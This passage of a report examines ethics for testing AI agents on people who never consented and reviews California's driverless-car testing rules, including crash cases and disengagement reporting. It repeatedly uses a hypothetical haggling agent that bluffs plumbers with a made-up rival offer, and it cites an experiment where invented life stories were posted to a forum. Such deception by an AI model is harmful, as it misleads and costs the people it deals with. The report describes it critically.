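An expert panel rejected this kind of proxy consent in its guidelines for cluster trials, the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012). The panel reasoned that a person who consents for someone else should know that person's values well, and normally does so only when the other cannot decide. A gatekeeper may let researchers into an organisation or keep them out if the position carries that authority and the members recognise it. Individual participants must still consent unless an ethics committee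 waives the requirement.

The moderators of an online forum can stand in for its members fairly well. The r/ChangeMyView moderators enforce rules that members know about, and they said they would have refused the Zurich experiment. A refusal should have been enough to stop it, but their permission would not have entitled the researchers to profile individual members.

A gatekeeper can also make some secret tests more acceptable. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) discusses studies that expose people to the harm being studied. In one, University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the Linux project, without telling the maintainers, to show weaknesses in how volunteers review contributions. The researchers could have first asked the project's leaders, who could have kept the secret from the reviewers and made sure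 that no flawed code got through, much as an employer runs a drill with fake phishing emails.

Plumbers have no such leader. A trade association could advise the company, but it has no authority over its members' inboxes, and many plumbers will not belong to it. Even medical researchers interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* reported trouble finding anyone with legitimate authority over a town or social group.

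### Consultation and disclosure in emergency research

A patient whose heart has stopped cannot consent to a trial, and researchers do not know in advance who the next patient will be. Since 1996, a Food and Drug Administration rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has let review boards approve some emergency trials without consent. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also try to reach a relative if there is time.

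The rule adds two safeguards for the public. Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. They can do this without knowing who the patients will be, because they know which area the ambulances serve. They must also publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before the trial, and the results afterwards.

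Consultation lets the community comment on a study, but the review board decides whether to approve it. The people who come to a meeting may also differ from those who later need an ambulance. The philosopher Jonathan Herington told the OHRP workshop that communities disagree about risks and benefits, and that a decision on their behalf lacks legitimacy without a clear political authority. Researchers cannot always exclude people who object, because excluding them may mean stopping the study.

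Researchers can consult the members of an online forum much as they might consult the residents of an area served by an ambulance service. They could post their plan on the forum, answer questions for two weeks and publish their response to the objections. The most active members would probably dominate the discussion, but the Zurich researchers would at least have learned that many people objected to invented life stories. As with any announced test, the experiment would have lost some realism.

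The people who receive an agent's emails may live anywhere and have nothing in common except that somebody's agent wrote to them. The company could still ask a sample of, say, 200 tradespeople what they think of the trial. These tradespeople could not consent for anyone else, but they would probably tell the company to stop the agent from bluffing.

Emergency research is a weak precedent for such a trial. Its exception to consent is justified because an unconscious patient cannot answer and may benefit from the treatment. Neither reason applies to a plumber, who can answer an email and gains nothing from the haggling.

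### Notice with an opt-out

Researchers can also tell people about a study and include everyone who does not object. *Benzodiazepine-Free Cardiac Anesthesia for Reduction of Postoperative Delirium* reports a trial in which 20 North American heart-surgery centres compared policies on drugs used in anaesthesia. Ethics boards waived individual consent. Patients received a letter explaining that their hospital was studying different policies and collecting anonymised data from their records, and that they could have their information left out. This opt-out did not cover the hospital's drug policy.

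People may notice an AI agent but not what happens to their data. Leonardo Borges, an engineer, built an agent called Liv and used it for two months in group chats with friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. She had accepted Liv as a member of the group, but nobody had explained that the photo was now in a memory store that one member owned and she could not inspect. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, conclude that consenting to an agent's presence is different from consenting to its processing of the messages. Their evidence is Borges's own experience and twelve interviews with group members, so it cannot show how common the misunderstanding is, but the distinction holds even if most people understand it.

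A notice about a test has to state that an AI agent is present, that someone is running an experiment, and what happens to people's words. A forum could put this in a pinned post and let members exclude their accounts from the test, but people who rarely visit would miss it. Weijer and colleagues regard leaflets and posters as a sign of respect when consent is impossible, but not as consent.

The plumber could get the same information at the top of the agent's first email, with a link to refuse. This would take little effort, and as with a notice to subscribers, the company would not have to reveal which version of the agent was writing. But the plumber must not lose the job by refusing. The subscriber would therefore have to be willing to write the emails herself, and she may prefer to try another plumber. The company would also have to store the addresses of everyone who refused, even though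 they want nothing to do with the trial, so that other subscribers' agents don't email them.

Another danger is that organisations will use notices when they could have asked for consent. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes a growing trend of cluster trials waiving consent without proper justification. A company could do the same by pointing to a sentence at the bottom of an email.

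### Approval by a public authority

An elected government, or a regulator answerable to one, can represent people nobody can identify. It already represents the plumber, the rival firm and the subscriber if they live in its territory, so it is the only one of these substitutes that can decide collectively for scattered recipients. It can also refuse a test, attach conditions to it or stop it later, as some governments do with driverless cars.

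Van de Poel calls this a form of collective consent and identifies a weakness in it. If 5 million subscribers like cheaper repairs, for example, a legislature may approve the haggling agent even though plumbers lose money. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had earlier proposed letting a group of people with similar interests consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel objects that one member can block the project if the group must be unanimous, and that it is doubtful whether a majority's agreement still counts as informed consent.

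A public authority is often poorly placed to decide on behalf of a forum's members. The members may live in dozens of countries, and a regulator in one of them knows less about the forum's customs than the moderators do. Agents' emails also cross borders, so an authority could approve a trial for its own residents but have no right to speak for many of the recipients. The authority would also depend on the company for most of its information about what the agent does.

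### Debriefing and compensation

If nobody asked people beforehand, the company can still tell them afterwards. Mollen cites two bioethicists, Sommers and Miller, who would excuse researchers from this debriefing only if they cannot practicably do it, the deception is innocuous and no reasonable person would object to the study. The haggling trial fails at least the first condition, because the company has the plumber's address in its logs and can use it to make contact. In a forum, researchers can post a general announcement and also reply under each comment, so that people learn which conversation was part of the test.

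Debriefing corrects a false belief, but SACHRP notes that telling outsiders about a study may harm the research subject. The plumber might blame the subscriber for the bluff, so the company would have to explain that its software made up the rival offer.

Repayment looks harder because nobody knows what each plumber would have charged otherwise, but a randomised test helps. Suppose the company compares a truthful agent with one that bluffs, and plumbers who deal with the bluffing agent earn $30 less per job on average. The company cannot tell who would have held out for the full price, but it can pay every plumber in that group $30 per job. For 10,000 jobs, this would cost $300,000. Some plumbers would get too much, and a plumber who lost $80 would get too little, but the company would have a financial reason to care about people it now ignores. A firm that never got the job would still receive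 nothing, because it does not appear in the logs. Money would also do little for a forum member who no longer trusts that the other members are human.

Medical researchers can sometimes avoid needing a substitute for consent by keeping the risk away from outsiders. When they deliberately infect volunteers, they can isolate them until they are no longer contagious, which shifts the burden to the volunteers. According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, strict isolation and biosafety can reduce the risk to others to near zero, which removes the need for their consent.

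The standards for these medical studies also require researchers to show that no other method would give equivalent results, and Sen and colleagues suggest that social research could learn from these standards. A company testing a haggling agent would struggle to meet that requirement, because it could instead pay 500 plumbers to quote for real jobs and tell them that some of the customers would be AI agents, without revealing which. The plumbers might bargain a little differently, but the company would know who they were, and each could refuse to take part.

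## How does California permit driverless-car tests among people who never agreed to them?

California requires a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads, and a company must test with a human in the driver's seat before testing without one. Arizona had no process for checking the safety of such tests before Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg there in March 2018. Neither state asks pedestrians for consent. In California, a public authority decides on behalf of people nobody can identify, and the system's failures are well documented.

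### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Its software variously classed her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. The design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The software did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The company relied on the safety driver, the person in a test car who watches the system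 and takes over when needed.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked what its drivers were doing, although a camera in the car filmed them.

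The NTSB listed two further factors: Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona had not overseen the testing well enough. Pedestrians often cross where they shouldn't, though, and here a brick pattern on the median looked like a path, despite signs forbidding crossing. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive drivers, and that the state have experts assess each plan. None of its findings or recommendations concerned telling people on the street about the tests.

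### From the 2012 law to the 2026 rules

California's Legislature allowed tests with a driver in 2012 and left the details to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. In early April 2018, two weeks after Herzberg's death, new rules allowed tests and commercial services without a driver. The DMV had filed these rules in February, before the crash, so they were not a response to it, according to a note in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.30*.

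The DMV adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026. They set a minimum number of test miles for each stage, allow driverless trucks on the roads, and let the DMV impose milder penalties than taking away a permit. They also replace disengagement reports, which counted how often a car's self-driving mode switched off, with other safety data. By June, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

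### From safety driver to commercial service

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its cars under controlled conditions before using public roads. Those conditions must resemble the cars' intended operating conditions as closely as practicable. The company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, which gives injured bystanders some protection even though nobody knows in advance who they will be.

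In the first stage, every car has a safety driver. Drivers need a three-year licence history with at most one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. They also need training, including practice in recovering from dangerous situations. The company may give rides to members of the public but cannot charge for them.

These checks might not have saved Herzberg. The NTSB found that the Uber driver's licence, experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash. California requires safety drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over at once, but its testing rules do not specifically require a second crew member or a camera that detects when a driver looks away. The rules leave that choice to the company, and Uber chose badly. A company can describe such measures when it explains how it manages risk,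 and the DMV can ask about them.

In the second stage, the company tests without anyone in the driver's seat. Remote staff must be able to communicate with the car, and the company must give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with it. The third stage is deployment, which means operating outside a testing programme and usually involves a commercial service. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for this stage. These are the minimum distances for vehicles meant to run without a driver:

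| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver before driverless testing | Driverless test miles before deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Other vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Heavy-duty trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

At each stage, truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the required miles outside California if they report on that testing. The Assembly committee's summary of the requirements mentions the second set of miles only for heavy vehicles, but the DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), correctly says that the mileage applies "at each phase".

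The required 50,000 miles is a small amount of driving. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, so together they cover 50,000 miles about every two days. The requirement should expose common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If a fault causes one serious crash per million miles on average, a company has about a 5% chance of seeing such a crash in 50,000 miles.

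### The safety case and its limits

Because a company cannot find every danger by driving, it must also describe its safety case when it applies for a permit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The description covers 14 topics, including testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and the company's response to incidents. It must explain how the company will support other road users, as well as passengers, after a crash. If a topic does not apply, the company must explain why.

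The DMV reviews a description of the evidence, not all of the evidence itself. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the full material could be long and highly technical, and that no single safety standard covers these systems. It can bring in outside experts. Its review is still stricter than federal practice. The law firm Covington points out that federal safety assessments are voluntary and that companies have tended to submit only general descriptions.

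Before approving a deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington notes that the rules do not define this term. Some discretion is unavoidable because nobody can specify an acceptable risk for every street and type of vehicle. But pedestrians cannot look up how much risk the DMV will accept on their behalf, and two officials could reasonably disagree about the same application.

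A permit also applies to a particular operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a self-driving system is meant to work. For example, a company might limit its cars to certain city streets in dry weather. The company must do its test miles throughout this domain, and a deployed vehicle must be unable to drive itself outside the domain. Trucks also cannot use a local road with a speed limit of 25 mph or less unless it is on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses.

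A company needs the DMV's approval to expand into a new area, change its hours, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph or make certain other changes. For a car, it must usually also complete another 25,000 test miles. The company must state the software version when it applies to test, but an ordinary software update is not on the list of changes that need approval, so the same permit can cover a car whose driving has changed considerably. Requiring approval for every update would slow safety fixes, but a new version can also introduce a fault that the earlier testing could not have found.

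### Cruise and the need for smaller penalties

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In eight years it took action against two companies. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021. The other was Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

In August 2023, another state body, the California Public Utilities Commission, let Cruise expand its commercial service to run around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut down the service, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It would have had no power to order the cut if Cruise had refused.

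On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. According to the Assembly committee, Cruise was accused of misleading officials by pausing the video before the dragging. The DMV then took away Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors eventually abandoned the robotaxi service.

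The 2026 rules let the DMV order the kind of restriction it had to negotiate with Cruise. It can reduce the number of vehicles, restrict where, when and in what weather they operate, or make the company put a safety driver back in. It can do this immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem. A regulator with only one very severe penalty may hesitate to use it, so milder ones should make early action more likely. There is little evidence yet of how the DMV will use these restrictions.

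Smaller penalties do not stop a company from hiding what happened. The DMV can immediately suspend a deployment permit if a company misrepresents safety information, but someone has to discover the misrepresentation first. The rules require vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the disputed part of the Cruise video came after the collision. The DMV can also demand later footage, though the 30-second rule does not require vehicles to record any.

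### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Lurie contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo later updated them to handle dark traffic lights better.

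A stopped driverless car can make hundreds of people late or hold up an ambulance without causing a crash, so crash counts miss these harms. The DMV can refuse or suspend a permit over an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", which could cover a patient whose ambulance is stuck, but hardly covers commuters in a traffic jam. The new data requirements will count a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane if somebody has to retrieve or drive it, but not one that waits ten minutes and then drives on by itself.

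The blackout also exposed a weakness of staged testing. Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than the rules require. But ordinary driving gives a company little practice with hundreds of its cars meeting the same unusual problem at once. Some human drivers may handle a dark traffic light better than others, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

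Since 1 July 2026, companies applying to run light driverless vehicles have had to certify that they have an emergency line whose staff answer within 30 seconds and know what the vehicle is doing. Police and firefighters near a vehicle must also be able to speak to remote staff within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can order vehicles out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The Legislature ordered the phone line in a 2024 law after San Francisco's public-safety officials complained, but the requirement took effect six months after the blackout.

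The same law lets police report a driverless vehicle's traffic violations by issuing a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The Assembly committee dates this power to January 2026, but the date in the regulation is 1 July. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a case from September 2025, before police had this power, in which San Bruno officers watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn and could not issue a ticket because there was no driver.

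These notices carry no set penalty, so they are not really tickets, despite the headlines. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV may therefore depend on a company to report its own violation. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rodriguez that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He thinks the notices will matter only if they have consequences. The DMV could, for example, restrict a company's hours after repeated notices about driving at night, but the rules set no number of notices that should lead to a restriction.

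### Who speaks for the people on the street?

The California DMV took public comments on the 2026 rules from 25 April to 9 June 2025, and on two revised versions the following winter for about two weeks each. It also held a public hearing in San Francisco. According to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, attendees represented vehicle and technology manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies. This is a wider range of interests than most company ethics boards would hear from, but pedestrians without an organisation to represent them are unlikely to read 60 pages of vehicle regulations.

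Comments changed the rules, often in the industry's favour. Truck companies said that submitting every specific route would be burdensome, so the DMV dropped that proposed requirement. It also changed the definitions of remote staff to match industry standards. But it kept the restriction on trucks using slow local roads, citing the complexity of places such as residential neighbourhoods and school zones. It also did not narrow its definition of a safety case, which some commenters considered broader than the industry's usual one.

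Once the rules are in place, people have much less influence over any particular test. Before driverless testing, a company must tell local authorities the start date, the hours, the number of vehicles, the roads and whom to contact. The DMV's rules give those authorities no veto. The rules don't require this notice for tests with a safety driver, the kind of test that killed Herzberg. Before approving driverless deployment, the DMV must give public notice and wait 30 days.

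The Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxis, so a company may need to satisfy two state bodies. This gives a city another place to object, though its objection may fail. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request for citywide commercial service. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours, and believed many more incidents went unreported. The commission approved Cruise's expansion that August, and by September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

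Letting the state decide could keep a few local opponents from blocking a technology that might save lives elsewhere, and it gives companies one set of rules across cities. But San Francisco's officials knew about the blocked streets before the state acted on them. A city could have a right to set conditions on tests, such as keeping the cars away from fire stations, without having a right to ban the tests. The new power to clear an area in an emergency partly meets this need, but it applies only once the emergency has begun.

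The DMV's rules also give people who choose to ride in a driverless test car more information about data collection than they give bystanders. A company must tell passengers who are members of the public what personal information it collects about them and how it will use it. The definition of personal information covers passengers and the vehicle's owner or lessee, but not a pedestrian whom the cameras film crossing the road.

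### Trust and the crash figures

People who ride in driverless cars trust them more than people who share the road with them. In a survey by SafeTREC, a road-safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, 72.5% of riders trusted the cars' safety, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco and 47% of other drivers. Some of the gap probably exists because people who distrust driverless cars don't ride in them. A company that surveys only its customers will overestimate public trust.

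In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 85% about driverless trucks, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. These answers suggest that many people would accept driverless cars under rules they trusted, though feeling concerned or reassured is not the same as refusing or consenting.

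Crash counts give only a rough idea of whether the concern is justified. Companies reported 927 crashes nationally in the 12 months before the June hearing. Since federal reporting began in 2021, they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, including seven with serious injuries, and two deaths. The Assembly committee calls the technology "life-saving" and mentions the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year, but it does not compare crash rates. A fair comparison would need crashes per mile for both human drivers and driverless cars, on similar roads and with the same definition of a crash. Many human drivers never report minor bumps, so raw totals could make driverless cars look worse than they are.

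It is also hard to tell from the totals who caused a crash. In one analysis that the committee cites, 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. A driverless car can contribute to such a crash even when it is hit from behind, for example by braking suddenly. Federal regulators investigated Cruise in 2023 over complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason, and closed the case after a software recall.

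### Reactions to the 2026 rules

Truck developers, which had already moved much of their testing to states such as Texas, welcomed the rules. One developer, Kodiak, said the rules would let innovation proceed under strong state oversight, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Another, Aurora, was encouraged to see a path for driverless freight. Waymo said only that it was reviewing the rules. Covington warns companies that permit changes may take time because they require more testing and paperwork, and that federal law might override some vehicle design requirements.

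The strongest opposition concerns trucks. Mishra (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2023 bill that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the roads. The DMV then worked on rules to allow them. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have vowed legal action. The DMV's permit test covers accidents and injuries, so drivers who expect to lose their jobs have no obvious way to raise that harm when a company applies. The Assembly committee considers the new enforcement powers an improvement but notes that the rules remove an earlier safety restriction by allowing heavy vehicles.

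Scott Smithmatungol, a San Bruno police sergeant, supported the new notices but told Rodriguez he wished they had existed when testing started. California had allowed driverless tests for eight years before police could formally report a driverless car's traffic violation to the company responsible.

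## What did disengagement reports measure, and why did California abolish them?

For more than a decade, the DMV's disengagement reports were the easiest way for outsiders to check on California's self-driving test cars. Each company reported how often its cars stopped driving themselves because of a failure or for safety. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, although the companies that filed them already questioned their value. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026, after the companies argued for other measures.

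### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement, for a car with a safety driver, as a deactivation of the self-driving mode when a failure was detected or when safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. For a driverless car, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. A company did not have to report when a driver switched off the system to go to lunch.

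Every company with a testing permit sent the California DMV a report by 1 January, covering the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the system, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. It also gave the number of miles each car drove itself each month. The DMV published the reports, which left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). Companies also did not have to report disengagements in commercial service.

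### How the reports became a ranking

Readers usually divided a company's test miles by its disengagements. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* did this for three companies in the last annual reports:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
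| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog called it frightening that Uber planned to launch robotaxis with Nuro given this record. The California DMV had warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, but the companies also used miles per disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) mentions a blog post in which Waymo announced that its figure had risen from 5,600 miles to 11,000.

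Taken at face value, miles per disengagement made Zoox's cars three times as good as Waymo's. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap. Zoox had only twenty disengagements, but the usual 95% range still puts it between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo. However, even a real difference in this ratio may have little to do with safety.

### An invented example: Alder and Birch

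Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each test for 100,000 miles. On the same busy city streets, Alder's software would make five mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody took over, and Birch's would make 20. On quiet suburban roads, each would make a tenth as many.

Alder tests in the city and tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, while Birch tests in the suburbs and tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely.

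| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Test roads | Busy city streets | Quiet suburban roads |
| Takeovers needed to prevent a crash | 5 | 2 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 95 | 3 |
| Total disengagements | 100 | 5 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Dangerous mistakes per 100,000 city miles | 5 | 20 |

Birch's ratio is 20 times better than Alder's, although its software is four times as dangerous on the same streets. Changing only the instructions to drivers would not correct the ranking. If Alder's drivers waited to take over, as Birch's do, and made only three precautionary takeovers, Alder would have eight disengagements and a ratio of 12,500, which is still worse than Birch's. Alder would rank above Birch only if it also moved its testing to the suburbs.

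Birch's drivers also have less time to react. If one of them takes over too late and hits a cyclist, Birch still has only five disengagements.

### What was wrong with the measure

The definition let companies decide when safety had "required" a takeover. Alder could replay its 100 takeovers in a simulator, conclude that 95 had been unnecessary, and report only the other five. Its ratio would rise from 1,000 to 20,000, the same as Birch's, without any change to the software. Robohub called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. Companies also reported the figures themselves, as The Robot Report points out, so readers could not easily tell a careful company from one that left things out.

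Worse, the ratio penalised caution. A safety driver who takes over early protects everyone on the street, as the death of Elaine Herzberg showed. But a company could improve its ratio by telling its drivers to wait. The reports can't show whether any company did this, because when a driver waits and the car handles the situation, there is no disengagement to report.

The exemption for deployed cars became more important as robotaxi services grew. All companies together reported 9.1 million test miles for the year to November 2023. They reported 4.5 million for the following year, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and more than 9 million for the last, for a three-year total of less than 24 million. Waymo alone drove more than twice that distance over roughly the same period, so most of its driving never entered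 the reports. A company's ratio could even fall if it moved its most reliable cars into commercial service, because only its newer and less reliable cars would still count.

Deployed cars were exempt from the state's crash reporting too, though federal rules still applied. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo's reports to the DMV omitted a six-car pile-up in January 2025 that involved one of its cars and killed a man and his dog. They also omitted a collision the next month that injured a cyclist. A regulator would need the report to find out whether the Waymo car caused the pile-up.

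A 2024 California bill, *AB3061*, would have closed both gaps by requiring companies to report every disengagement, collision and traffic violation from July 2025, whether the car was in testing or in service. The exemption for disengagements was still in force in February 2026.

### The DMV's reason, and the case for keeping the reports

The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it had removed disengagement reporting because the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights". An earlier draft of the new rules had still required disengagement data when a company applied to change a driverless permit. The industry opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The DMV agreed with commenters who proposed counting system failures instead, which would spare companies the work of reporting routine takeovers.

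The DMV says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the regulation covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were reporting routine deactivations, such as those for lunch breaks, the DMV could have told them to stop. It could also have defined a precautionary takeover and required companies to report their miles by road type. The reports gave the road type only for disengagements, so nobody could calculate separate ratios for busy and quiet roads. Those ratios would have made Alder and Birch much easier to compare.

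The reports were also more useful for following one company over time than for ranking several. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have become worse, or it may have moved to harder roads or told its drivers to be more careful. A regulator cannot tell which from the ratio alone, but a fall of two-thirds shortly before a planned launch is a good reason to ask. Consumer Watchdog publicised the fall while campaigning against an Uber ballot measure on liability, so it had a motive to choose the worst explanation. But it could not have raised the question without the public reports.

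### What replaced them

The new rules require five kinds of regular report. The first covers what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction in the self-driving system, or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably sustaining its part of the driving. It includes degraded performance. During testing, a company must report each time a safety driver takes over in response to such a failure. The California DMV's testing rules require this whatever a simulation predicts would have happened, so Alder could no longer use its simulator to excuse a failure.

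But Alder would still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Uber's software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, although no part of it had broken down. If a safety driver had taken over in time, the old rule would clearly have covered the takeover, because safety required it. Under the new rule, a company could argue that the software had worked as designed but misjudged the scene. The new rule's mention of degraded performance is a fair reply to that argument, but the company still makes the first judgement.

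An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it. The company must report how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles got stuck within 50 metres of each other. That last detail would have been useful during the San Francisco blackout.

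Hard braking counts if the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. That is about half of gravity, enough to throw a passenger against the seat belt. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, so the measure misses hard braking on slower residential streets. The report includes what the system identified as the reason for braking, which can be "no recognized object". This helps to distinguish braking for a child from braking for nothing. The DMV dropped a plan to make companies explain each event's causes and what they had done about them, because commenters considered it too much work.

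Companies must also send the DMV their full federal crash reports for collisions in California, even if the federal government stops requiring those reports. Finally, they must report the miles each vehicle drives itself, which are needed to convert the other counts into rates.

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures leading to a takeover | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for vehicles that need a person ready to take over |
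| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for driverless vehicles |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Collisions | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

The collision and mileage reports now add robotaxi services to the state's data, but the California DMV's deployment rules still leave a gap. If a robotaxi in commercial service malfunctions and pulls over at the kerb, the operator doesn't have to include the incident in any of its regular failure reports, because the car didn't block a lane and nobody was in the driver's seat to take over. The DMV can ask about such an incident only if it learns of it some other way.

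Collision reporting began immediately and monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The last disengagement reports cover a period that ended in November 2025. Apart from collisions, most of the testing in the nine months between seems to fall under neither system. The new figures also cannot continue the old series, because they count different events.

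The rules specify what companies must send to the DMV, but the sections on these reports do not require the DMV to publish anything, so it is unclear what the public will see. The old section did not require publication either, but the DMV published the reports anyway and may do so again. Companies must supply a version with confidential business information removed, which the DMV may have to release under the state's public records law. If the DMV stops publishing the reports, residents will have to request data they could once download every year, which would leave them worse off even if the new data is better.

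### What test miles can prove

The most direct measure of safety is how often cars crash, but serious crashes are too rare for a short test to measure. If a car averages *r* serious crashes per mile, the chance that it has none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a company drives *n* miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper bound on its serious crash rate is about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate the chance of having no crashes would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

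If a company completes the minimum of 50,000 test miles for a new stage without a crash, the bound on its crash rate is 3/50,000, or one crash per 16,700 miles. Human drivers crash far less often. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and police record about 6 million crashes, or one per 550,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have a 40% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash. The million miles required of heavy trucks are more informative, but completing them without a crash would still only rule out rates above one crash per 333,000 miles.

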